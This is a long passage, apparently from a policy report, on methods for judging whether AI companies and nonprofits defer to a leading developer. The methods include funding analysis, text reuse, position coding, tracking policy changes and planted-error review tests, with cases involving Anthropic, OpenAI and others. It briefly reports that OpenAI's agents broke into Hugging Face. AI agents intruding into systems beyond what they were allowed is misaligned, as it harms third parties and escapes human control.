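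But Leading the Future endorsed both bills only after they had passed, when it gave up very little by supporting them, and it kept funding candidates who oppose strict regulation. It may be trying to keep two sets of donors happy by praising laws that OpenAI likes while helping politicians whom the investors like. A legislator should be cautious about treating its support for SB 315 as an opinion independent of OpenAI's, or as proof that OpenAI gives it orders.

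A personal connection is much weaker evidence of a developer's influence than a say in decisions. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, proposed two ballot measures in 2026 to create watchdogs for AI companies. OpenAI found that his stepsister worked at Anthropic and asked a state commission to investigate his ties to the technology industry. According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026), Oldham said he and his stepsister had not been close for twenty years and that he had written the measures himself with help from chatbots. Anthropic said it had no part in the measures and opposed them. Oldham withdrew them and blamed intimidation, mainly by OpenAI.

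### What Common Sense Media gained and gave up

Common Sense Media's agreement with OpenAI is easier to analyse because both sides had published their demands before they negotiated. OpenAI's ballot measure largely repeated existing California law, which required chatbot companies to have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they were talking to an AI. Common Sense Media wanted new bans on what children could use. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) reports that, under the terms of each measure, the one with more votes would win, so either side could have lost everything it proposed.

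The joint measure went well beyond OpenAI's opening position. Besides the independent audits, it added bans on advertising aimed at children and on chatbots simulating romantic relationships with them. Common Sense Media gave up its proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on sexually explicit chatbots. Both sides made concessions, as an outsider would expect if they had bargained rather than if one had adopted the other's view.

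James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, presented the result as a victory. "We wrote this initiative to protect kids, and we welcome OpenAI's full support," he said, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*, adding that competing measures would have confused voters. But OpenAI's $10 million pledge gave the nonprofit another reason to settle. Still, the money would have paid to promote the agreed text, and a group can accept such help without changing its opinion of the risks.

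Common Sense Media's research had concluded that companion chatbots were too dangerous for minors. The agreement does not contradict that finding, since an organisation can believe a stronger law is necessary and still accept a weaker one it expects to pass. A legislator who wants to know what the nonprofit thinks about the danger should therefore read its research, because its support for the joint measure is better evidence of what it thought it could win. There would have been reason to suspect deference if it had stopped publishing such findings after the deal, or softened them without new evidence.

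The same caution applies to Adam's Law, the chatbot law that California enacted in September 2026 and named after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. The law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including sexually explicit material and encouragement of self-harm. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in negotiating the text. OpenAI also said it was happy to support the bill. Anthropic secured an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18, so any support from Anthropic would be weak evidence that the law's requirements are workable.

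### The Youth AI Safety Institute

PulseAugur's *AI Safety Institute Faces Conflict of Interest Concerns* reports that Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation both fund the Youth AI Safety Institute. The technology writer John Gruber compared the arrangement to "foxes funding the henhouse inspector". Two rival funders may be safer than one, because neither gains if the institute goes easy on the other. But both could still benefit from lenient standards for the whole industry.

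Readers may also assume from the OpenAI Foundation's name that it is more separate from the company than it is. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, reports that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. A grant from the foundation should therefore count as money from OpenAI until the institute shows that the company has no influence over it. The grant agreements would show how easily either funder could withdraw, who chooses the products to test, and whether the institute can publish a bad result for ChatGPT or Claude without a funder's approval.

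## Third check: comparing safety documents and policy positions

Knowing who funds an organisation and who votes on its positions tells an outsider what pressure it is under. To find out how close it has come to the leading developer, the outsider has to compare what the two have published. There are two ways to do this. Text reuse measures how much wording two documents share. Position coding compares each organisation's answers to a fixed list of questions, however those answers are worded.

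An outsider may need both a program that looks for identical phrases and a person who compares meanings. In the jailbreak rating scales from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, the program would find one shared heading and the person would find four.

### Measuring shared wording

The simplest method lists every run of, say, seven consecutive words in each document and counts the runs that appear in both. A copied passage of twelve words contains six such runs. Two people writing separately about the same subject will rarely have even one in common, apart from stock phrases. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) used seven-word runs to search twenty years of scientific papers.

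Copiers often edit what they copy, so a program can treat each shared run of text as a seed and extend it in both directions. *STEREO* (2021) applied this method to 4.2 million scientific publications. This method can recognise a copied passage as a single piece even if the copier added a sentence in the middle.

The program also needs a rule for how many differences to tolerate. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) borrows one that biologists use to match genetic sequences. The rule adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for words that differ or that only one text contains, and picks the pair of passages with the highest total. The paper illustrates this with the openings of two state bills, one from Alaska and one from North Carolina. If each matching word adds two points and each difference subtracts one, the longest phrase the two openings share exactly,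 "compact for a balanced budget", scores 10. If the program accepts three small differences, it can match 13 words and score 23.

Eight of those 13 words come from the standard formula for adding an article to existing law, so bills on unrelated subjects could share them. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) had annotators label such boilerplate for removal.

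Safety frameworks also contain boilerplate. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European code of practice asks for measurable risk tiers. Two companies that use these phrases may both be quoting the law. An outsider should collect the relevant laws, the Seoul commitments and any published templates, then delete every passage in either framework that matches one of them, along with quotations and reference lists. The outsider can then compare what remains and check how much of the leading developer's wording also appears in frameworks from companies with no tie to it.

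Shared wording is good evidence of shared policy, at least among legislators. Linder and colleagues tested their method for measuring shared text on about 500,000 state bills. Bills shared more text when their sponsors had similar ideologies, and when a national association of legislatures had classified them as covering the same policy.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

Organisations can also hold the same position without sharing any wording. METR quotes several companies' thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's covers a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, OpenAI's covers meaningful help to "novice" actors, and the Emirati developer G42's covers help to someone with only introductory experience of biology. The three definitions have no three consecutive words in common, but they set roughly the same threshold.

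Of the three definitions, only OpenAI's measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and this detail would help to identify a follower. Two companies could easily decide separately to worry about novices, but coincidence would be a much weaker explanation if a smaller company's threshold also used 2021 as its baseline.

To compare positions systematically, an outsider writes a list of questions before reading the follower's documents. Useful questions cover subjects on which frameworks differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies several, including how often developers test, how much margin they leave between test results and a danger threshold, and whether they would delete a dangerous model or only pause its development. Asking whether organisations support testing doesn't help, because nearly all of them do.

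Two coders then answer every question for every organisation, using only its published documents and without seeing each other's answers. A third person should first remove names and logos, because a coder who already suspects a nonprofit of following Anthropic may interpret vague sentences as agreement. If the coders often disagree, the questions are probably too vague and need rewriting. The coders should record silence as "no position", because two organisations that both fail to mention a risk have not agreed about it.

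### An example with 40 questions

Suppose a smaller developer gives the same answer as the leading developer on 34 of 40 questions, or 85%. Ten comparable companies with no tie to the leading developer agree with it on an average of 24 questions, or 60%. The smaller developer's excess agreement is

(0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.63

The score runs from 0, for a company that agrees with the leading developer no more than the others do, to 1, for a company that agrees on everything. The comparable companies disagree with the leading developer on 16 questions and this company on only 6, which is 63% fewer. Statisticians use the same formula to check agreement between the two coders, replacing the 0.60 with the agreement they would reach by guessing.

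A company with a 60% chance of agreeing on each question would reach 34 or more matches about once in 1,700 tries if its answers were unrelated to one another. Real answers tend to go together, since a company that wants outside testing probably wants several related things, so a high total is less surprising than that figure suggests. The outsider should therefore list the total for each of the ten comparable companies. A total of 34 stands out if the highest of these is 27, but not if a company with no tie to the leading developer reached 33. The result also depends on the coders' judgement, since the excess would fall to 0.44 if they had counted three of the 34 matches as mismatches.

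The comparison group has to work under the same laws and templates as the follower. Suppose a law that applies to all the companies in the example settles 12 of the 40 questions. The comparable companies match the leading developer on those 12 and on 12 of the other 28, or 24 in total. If the outsider instead chooses foreign companies that the law doesn't cover, they might match on only 17. Compared with them, an ordinary local company with 24 matches would have an excess of 0.30 and look like a follower, even though it had only obeyed the law.

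With the right comparison group, the smaller developer's excess is 0.63 whether the outsider keeps or drops the 12 legal questions, because nobody disagrees on them.

The comparison organisations should also be of the same type. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 organisations' answers to a 2020 European Commission questionnaire, using six questions about concerns over AI and six about possible legal requirements, all rated from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The average was 4.3 for the concerns and 4.5 for the requirements, so two organisations both calling human oversight important would mean little. Businesses averaged 4.18 on the legal requirements and nonprofit campaign groups 4.72. An outsider who compared a nonprofit with a group of businesses could mistake that difference for the effect of a tie to a developer.

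### What twelve safety frameworks have in common

METR's list of nine common elements shows how easily agreement that comes from a shared source can look like one organization following another. All twelve frameworks METR examined in December 2025 include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and seven include plans to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Six companies, including Microsoft and Anthropic, have all nine elements, so a comparison based only on this list would show those two agreeing on every item.

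That perfect score would be weak evidence that Microsoft followed Anthropic, because both companies could have drawn on METR's original idea, and the law now requires some of the same elements. METR also based the list on what the first three frameworks had in common, so comparing a framework against it shows resemblance to the leading developers but little else. Cohere's framework has only four of the nine elements, but it covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which are not on the list.

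SaferAI compared the same twelve companies in more detail and found large differences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each framework on 65 criteria that SaferAI adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. For eight of the companies, this table gives the number of METR's elements followed by SaferAI's score.

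| Developer | Common elements (of 9) | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
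| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

Anthropic's framework scored about 34%, so a company that had copied it would have scored about the same. Only OpenAI came close. The companies also have different strengths. Meta did better than Anthropic at analysing risks but much worse on governance, while xAI matched Anthropic on analysis but scored only 5% on treating risks. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic. Simple copying would not have spread the best practices across so many companies.

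The scores don't rule out selective copying. A company could copy Anthropic's thresholds but not its governance rules and get a low score. It would also lose points if it copied Anthropic's promises but weakened them, because SaferAI gives less credit for "may" than for "will". Several frameworks measure a company's risk against its competitors', so one company's standard depends on another's even without copying.

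A low score also doesn't mean that a company follows others. Cohere, which came last, declined to cover radiological, nuclear and self-replication risks, saying the research on them was immature. Whether or not that was wise, Cohere was disagreeing with several larger companies. SaferAI gave it no more than 10% for explaining its exclusions because SaferAI scores companies on how thorough their documentation is, not on their independence.

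Some gaps are common to the whole industry. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Identical omissions are weaker evidence of copying than identical mistakes, because companies can independently leave out something difficult.

One SaferAI researcher first scored three of the four areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. Because SaferAI did not use two blind coders, the study can't show how often people working separately would have given the same score. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. But it published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so an outsider could have someone else rescore a sample.

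### Positions in public comments

Most associations and nonprofits have no safety framework to compare, but many comment on proposed government rules. American agencies publish these comments, so outsiders can compare the positions that many organizations took on the same questions at the same time.

The closest precedent for using such comparisons to detect a company's influence comes from outside AI. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) combined comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of corporate foundations. In the year after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the company and the nonprofit were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule. The nonprofit's comment was also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments on that rule were. The paper accounted for how similar each company and nonprofit usually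 were, and checked that similarly worded comments did not express opposite opinions.

The nonprofits may have changed their comments in return for money. Bertrand and colleagues describe a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. Around the time of the gift, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the scientific evidence "unclear". Or the companies may have funded nonprofits that already agreed with them, just when that agreement became useful. That would explain the results only if the companies timed their gifts very precisely. Even then, a regulator who didn't know about the grants could misread the nonprofits' decision to comment.

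Research on comments about AI has addressed different questions. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups, in contrast with the common worry that AI companies dominate regulation by supplying technical evidence nobody else can match. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

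Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and government sources at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations supplying the legal and government evidence. A well-documented comment from an association may therefore still present its members' case, only more formally.

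Of 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Only ten of the 38 were businesses. The rest were thirteen civil society groups, nine universities and six trade associations.

These figures can't show whether anyone deferred to a leading developer. In this study, a nonprofit that cites Anthropic's system card would appear to use outside evidence because it isn't citing itself. Tran and colleagues also did not examine why commenters cited a source or whether regulators considered it. An outsider could adapt their method by tracing a nonprofit's safety citations to their original sources and counting how many come from one developer.

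The researchers also removed near-identical comments to count each piece of evidence only once. In one pair of letters, an animation artist and a small-business owner with clients in the entertainment industry made the same complaint about large technology companies in almost the same words. Somebody looking for followers should start with letters like these and find out who wrote the template.

*The People Have Spoken*, a 2025 Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, studied policy positions instead of citations. The White House had asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan and published 10,068 responses. The researchers read 45 of them closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the full set by worldview. The six possible labels included "accelerationist" and "safety advocate", and most responses received two.

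They found that established suppliers of business technology often emphasised responsible use, while frontier developers and internet platforms mostly wanted speed. Few companies other than Anthropic argued for safety, so most other large companies were not following its lead on the issue, at least in their advice to the White House.

The labels are too broad to identify followers. Meta and Anthropic are both labeled "national security hawks", but Meta opposed export controls on openly published models, and Anthropic wanted to restrict powerful models outside allied countries. If each response received two of the six labels at random, two responses would share at least one label 60% of the time.

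Carvão and colleagues also counted trade associations as civil society, along with banks and private citizens, so their totals can't show whether associations agree with the companies that fund them. They checked Gemini's coding against that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the two models agreed on about 85% of the worldview labels. Kohli's study of AI judges found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which is a reason to be cautious about this agreement.

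### Where the two methods go wrong

Text reuse produces false alarms when both organisations have copied a template that the outsider never found. It can also exaggerate agreement between documents that differ in one important word. If a company copies a 20-word promise that it "will" pause a release and changes "will" to "may", 95% of the words still match, but the company has not committed to anything.

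The method misses copying when someone has thoroughly rewritten the text, which a chatbot can now do in seconds. Little shared wording is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it used to be. Extensive shared wording is still informative, but the outsider needs dates and earlier drafts to tell who copied whom.

Position coding depends heavily on the choice of questions. If they all come from the leading developer's framework, the coders will never record a risk that only the follower considered. Counting every question equally can also mislead, because a nonprofit could disagree with OpenAI on ten minor points and adopt its view on the one that decides whether a dangerous model is released. The outsider should choose the few most important questions in advance and report the answers to those separately.

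Both methods compare what organisations write, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI notes that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, although it promised in its framework to share test results. The choice of documents can also reverse a ranking. SaferAI looked only at frameworks and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, considered a wider range of evidence and gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

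The most serious error is to mistake informed reliance for deference, since either could produce 34 matches out of 40. To help tell them apart, the coders can record whether the organisation gives its own reason or test result for each matching answer. An organisation that does so for 20 of its 34 matches has probably done some checking. If it does so for none, the outsider should ask to see the reasoning behind its answers before counting its agreement as a second opinion.

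## Fourth check: what the organisation does when the leading developer changes its position

A smaller developer that gives the same answers as a leading developer on 34 of 40 questions may have settled all 34 at once, by adopting a framework it liked, and never reconsidered them. When the leading developer changes one of those answers, the smaller company has to decide whether to change its own. Ten such changes over several years give an outsider ten chances to see how the company makes these decisions.

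Changes in position are also easier to interpret than fixed positions. Two organisations with the same outlook, funders and legal obligations may agree on most questions for as long as they exist. Those lasting similarities explain why they agree, but not why both reverse a position in the same week.

Some changes in the leading developer's position are better tests of an organisation's independence than others. If the developer publishes a trial showing that its model helps novices more than expected, every organisation that reads the trial ought to reconsider, and many will reach the same conclusion. If the developer drops a safeguard because it costs too much, an organisation with its own evidence that the safeguard is necessary has no reason to drop it too.

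Financial economists use a similar method to study credit-rating agencies, which grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. Their lead-lag studies examine whether one agency's downgrades regularly come before another's. All the agencies read the same company accounts, so the researchers have to distinguish an agency that copies another from one that responds more slowly to the same news. An outsider studying AI organisations has to make the same distinction.

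### Recording each change

1. Date each revision by the leading developer, using changelogs or archived web pages. Choose which revisions to count before looking at the follower, and leave out any that a new law required.
2. Set a window, such as 90 days, and keep to it. An association whose board meets four times a year needs a longer window than a company whose chief executive posts on X.
3. Record whether the follower made the whole change within the window, part of it, or none of it.
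4. Record the evidence the follower gave. It may have run a test, reviewed the leading developer's evidence or offered no reason.
5. Look for changes that the follower made before the leading developer did.
6. Record what comparable organisations with no tie to the leading developer did in the same window.

Without the comparison organisations, an outsider would mistake shared reactions to news for imitation. Leading developers also consult people before they revise a policy. If a nonprofit advised Anthropic on a change in March and endorsed it on the day Anthropic announced it in May, the nonprofit may have influenced Anthropic. The outsider should therefore ask about earlier drafts and meetings.

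### An example with ten revisions

Suppose the leading developer makes ten revisions in three years, and the smaller developer matches seven of them within 90 days. Comparable companies match 20% of revisions in that time. At that rate, the chance of matching seven or more of the ten is about 1 in 1,160.

That probability is too low if the revisions depend on one another. Suppose they came in five pairs, and any company that adopted one revision in a pair always adopted the other. Seven or more matches would then require at least four of the five pairs, which has a probability of 0.0067, nearly eight times as high. An outsider who tests fifty organisations and reports only the highest score also has about a 4% chance of finding one this high even if none of them is following the developer.

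The choice of time window can matter even more. With a full-year window, the comparable companies might make half of the leading developer's changes. If the smaller developer's total were still seven, a total at least that high would occur by chance 17% of the time.

As with matching answers, a high total could reflect either deference or informed reliance, but the reasons behind the revisions help show which. Suppose the leading developer made ten revisions and cited new evidence for five of them. A company that adopted those five and two of the others may well have been responding to the evidence. A company that adopted only three of those five but four of the others was probably responding to something else.

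An organisation that never changes its position before the leading developer does looks more dependent than one that sometimes does, but it may change later because it is small and takes longer to finish its own work. If a company leaves its policy unchanged, an outsider has to ask whether it disagreed with the developer's change or no longer employs anyone who would notice it.

### The endorsements of Amodei's essay

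An outsider can apply this procedure to the quick endorsements of Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He called for embedded evaluators, and for coordinated limits among developers in democratic countries followed by agreements with authoritarian governments.

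Altman and Musk backed the essay on Saturday, September 12, the day it appeared (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Hassabis backed it on Sunday (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). An outsider who counted from September 12 would record all three as fast matches.

But two of the three companies had moved earlier. On July 14 Hassabis called for a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if tests of new models revealed major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Hassabis may not have been first, since The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* mentions that Anthropic had recently considered something similar. Also in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the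 American government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

OpenAI had also acted on its own evidence. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 25 days before the essay, announced that the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. The reasons given were the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's own framework. On September 6, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary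 slowdowns would become common.

Amodei's essay links to both Pachocki's essay and the employees' statement, and it reuses the statement's title as its slogan. OpenAI cannot have been deferring to Amodei's essay when it made its own decision about slowing down, because the essay came later and drew on the work of OpenAI's chief scientist.

OpenAI promised to give evaluators the same sort of access as employees only hours after Anthropic did. That left little time to work out what such access would involve or expose, although Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Developers already agreed on the general idea of outside testing. In July, Axios quoted Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, as saying that everyone at the frontier agreed on it.

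Musk's endorsement is the hardest to explain by prior evidence. An opinion article in The New Indian Express reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's own company called President Trump and stopped a proposed industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three top developers. A few weeks later Musk wrote that Amodei was right, without giving a reason. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic is also a major customer of Musk's data centres. Still, someone can oppose a particular regulator and also want a slower pace, and METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on August 26, after the lobbying and before Musk's endorsement.

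It is also unclear what Musk agreed to. Outlook India notes that his three-word reply outlined no specific policy, so a coder could not count it as a match with any of Amodei's three proposals. The New Indian Express article complains that none of the endorsements specified a rate of progress or required the endorser to give anything up. Delayed training runs and evaluators with working access passes would be better evidence of agreement.

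News summaries can also misstate an organisation's position. Outlook India reported that Google DeepMind was not endorsing the call to slow down. Hassabis, however, approved of the call's direction. An outsider should work from the original statement and record it as partial agreement.

Reactions outside the companies varied. Trump called fear of AI a hoax. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the proposal was too weak and wanted a complete pause. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, who advises Anthropic, agreed with Amodei. Three people are too few to prove anything, so an outsider would want many more reactions, with each person's ties recorded alongside their response.

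OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind also have their own models to study, so a quick response from them is weaker evidence of deference than an equally quick response from a ten-person nonprofit that had never mentioned the pace of AI development before September 12.

### Who followed Anthropic's revised scaling policy

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is a better case for this test, because some of the main reasons for it were unrelated to new evidence of safety. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, omits the earlier promise to pause and relies more on published goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry.

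People at Anthropic explained the change partly by competition. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, quotes Kaplan as saying that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also cites Holden Karnofsky, who said the old policy had put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. These may be good reasons for a company to rewrite its policy, but they give an outside organisation no reason to think the models are less dangerous than it thought in January.

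Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had argued for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A reader commenting on the post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi criticised Anthropic for abandoning many earlier promises.

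GovAI took a position between these. It welcomed the risk reports and thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place promises it would break, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The responses from outside Anthropic ranged from partial approval to accusations of bad faith. If these commentators had been deferring to Anthropic, more of them would have changed their views to match the new policy.

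Commentators who write long reviews of safety policies are the least likely to defer, so the companies and nonprofits that had quietly borrowed Anthropic's old commitment are more relevant to this check. Gallagher went further than GovAI and predicted that the rest of the industry would follow Anthropic in minimising its commitments. To test that prediction, an outsider could list every framework that, on February 23, contained a promise to pause, check which no longer contained it by the end of August, and compare the reasons each company gave. OpenAI was pausing training and adding safeguards that August, which does not fit the prediction well, although a company can tighten its practice and still loosen its written policy.

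A company that did drop its promise might have been responding to competition. Version 3.0 has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and several other companies' frameworks consider what rivals do. If Anthropic is no longer bound to pause, a rival has a commercial reason to remove its own promise even if it doesn't trust Anthropic's judgement. Removing it would show that the rival depends on Anthropic, but not that it defers to Anthropic's view of the risk.

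Counting each policy revision separately would exaggerate the evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2 and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on July 8, but an organisation that adopted version 3.0 and then kept its copy up to date has made only one important decision.

It would also help to know which of Anthropic's documents a follower had copied. Shortly before California's S.B. 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to satisfy the law. It described its scaling policy as its voluntary statement of best practice, which could go beyond legal requirements. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework is much thinner and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. A smaller developer that copied only the compliance framework could truthfully tell customers that it had adopted Anthropic's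 framework.

Anthropic wants other companies to copy its better practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then nearly always became more interested in the practice. Their products may well become safer as a result. But a company that adopts a safeguard to compete for engineers has not assessed whether the safeguard works, so its adoption is not further evidence that it does.

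### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

A draft federal AI law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked in the autumn of 2026. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden certain state laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* contrasts this with Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law.

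An organisation that followed Anthropic would have had to endorse the company's leaked draft bill, stay silent or explain why it now accepted weaker state powers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, publicly attacked the bill. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that it would leave people less protected against catastrophes than existing law does. States would lose the power to block a dangerous model, and federal officials would have to show that nothing short of a block could prevent the catastrophe. The court would also have to consider the harm to the developer.

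Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the same bill "pretty reasonable". He liked its provisions on auditors' access to information, but thought it weaker than a rival bill in the House and objected that auditors would not need a government licence. Calvin accepted Bullock's analysis but judged the bill more harshly. Both cite particular clauses and weigh them differently, so both have very probably examined the bill.

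Disagreement can also be second-hand. Thezvi called the draft unacceptable but admitted not having had time to read it, and relied on people who had. Because thezvi was open about this, readers could discount the opinion correctly. If a nonprofit copies Calvin's criticism of Anthropic without reading the bill, its opposition deserves no more weight than an endorsement from another nonprofit that hasn't read it either.

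Anthropic then made some concessions. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reported that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised to revise the language on state laws. Cimino explained that the thresholds came from California law and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them. In November, Amodei wrote in a passage thezvi quoted that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic changed its position after the critics objected, but their criticism may not have been its only reason, because the midterm elections came at about the same time and changed what Congress was likely to accept.

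Calvin also published nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct over the past year, including the February policy change and the draft bill. According to thezvi, Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, including the bill, but defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as waiting from February to June to make its Mythos-class models generally available.

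The exchange is good evidence that Calvin does not defer to Anthropic on legislation, but much weaker evidence that Encode could judge whether one of Anthropic's models is dangerous.

### Keeping a record of disagreements

After Anthropic changed its scaling policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, wrote that those who called the policy empty had again been proved right. A reader quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked whether anyone had a source showing that Yudkowsky had said this in advance, and was willing to give him credit only after seeing one.

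An organisation can answer that kind of question with a dated list of the leading developer's claims it has reviewed. Each entry should give the evidence it examined, whether it agreed, and what later happened. The list has to include agreements, because readers can't tell from disagreements alone whether the organisation objected to three claims out of five or out of five hundred. It should also include objections made in private, because when an evaluator persuades a developer to correct a mistake before publication, an outsider who sees only the corrected report will count an agreement.

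Suppose a careful reviewer would object to one in ten of a leading developer's claims. Given thirty claims, such a reviewer would agree with all thirty only 4% of the time, so thirty agreements in a row would be a warning. With ten claims the figure is 35%, so ten agreements in a row would mean little. Nobody knows the right objection rate for safety claims, but an outsider can estimate one from other people's reviews of the same reports.

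If funders start counting how often organisations disagree with the developer, organisations will find things to disagree about. A nonprofit could dispute the wording of a few footnotes every year and still accept every conclusion about whether a model was safe to release. The outsider should therefore look for objections to important conclusions, especially objections that put the organisation's money or access at risk.

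### Planting errors in a document

The leading developer may not make a real mistake for years. An organisation that wants to show its independence sooner could agree to review documents containing planted errors. Medical journals have tested their peer reviewers this way.

An independent organiser might insert ten mistakes into a draft system card, such as a wrong total in a table, a test result from an older version of the model, and a conclusion that contradicts the results above it. The organiser then makes two copies, identical except that one names the leading developer on the cover and the other names an unknown company, and assigns them at random to similar reviewers. If reviewers find fewer of the mistakes in the leading developer's copy, that would suggest deference, because a general lack of skill would affect both copies.

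Suppose reviewers find six of the ten errors under the unknown name and three under the famous one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 18% of the time. If reviewers found 24 of 40 and 12 of 40 across several documents, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the errors are equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't help a reviewer find the next.

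The test relies on deception, so it needs limits. The organisation's leaders should agree in advance that some documents in the coming year will contain errors, without knowing which. The leading developer should agree to the use of its name, because an outsider who circulates a false report under a company's name is committing forgery, whatever the motive. The organiser should use only documents that no release decision depends on, keep a sealed list of the errors, and reveal them as soon as the reviews are in, before anyone can quote the false figures. No planted error should contain information that would help an attacker.

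Reviewers' time is scarce, and people who feel tricked may cooperate less with the next real review. Reporting results for the organisation as a whole would be fairer than naming individuals. Advance warning makes people read more carefully than usual, so a poor score is more informative than a good one, which shows what an organisation can do when alert.

### Combining the four checks

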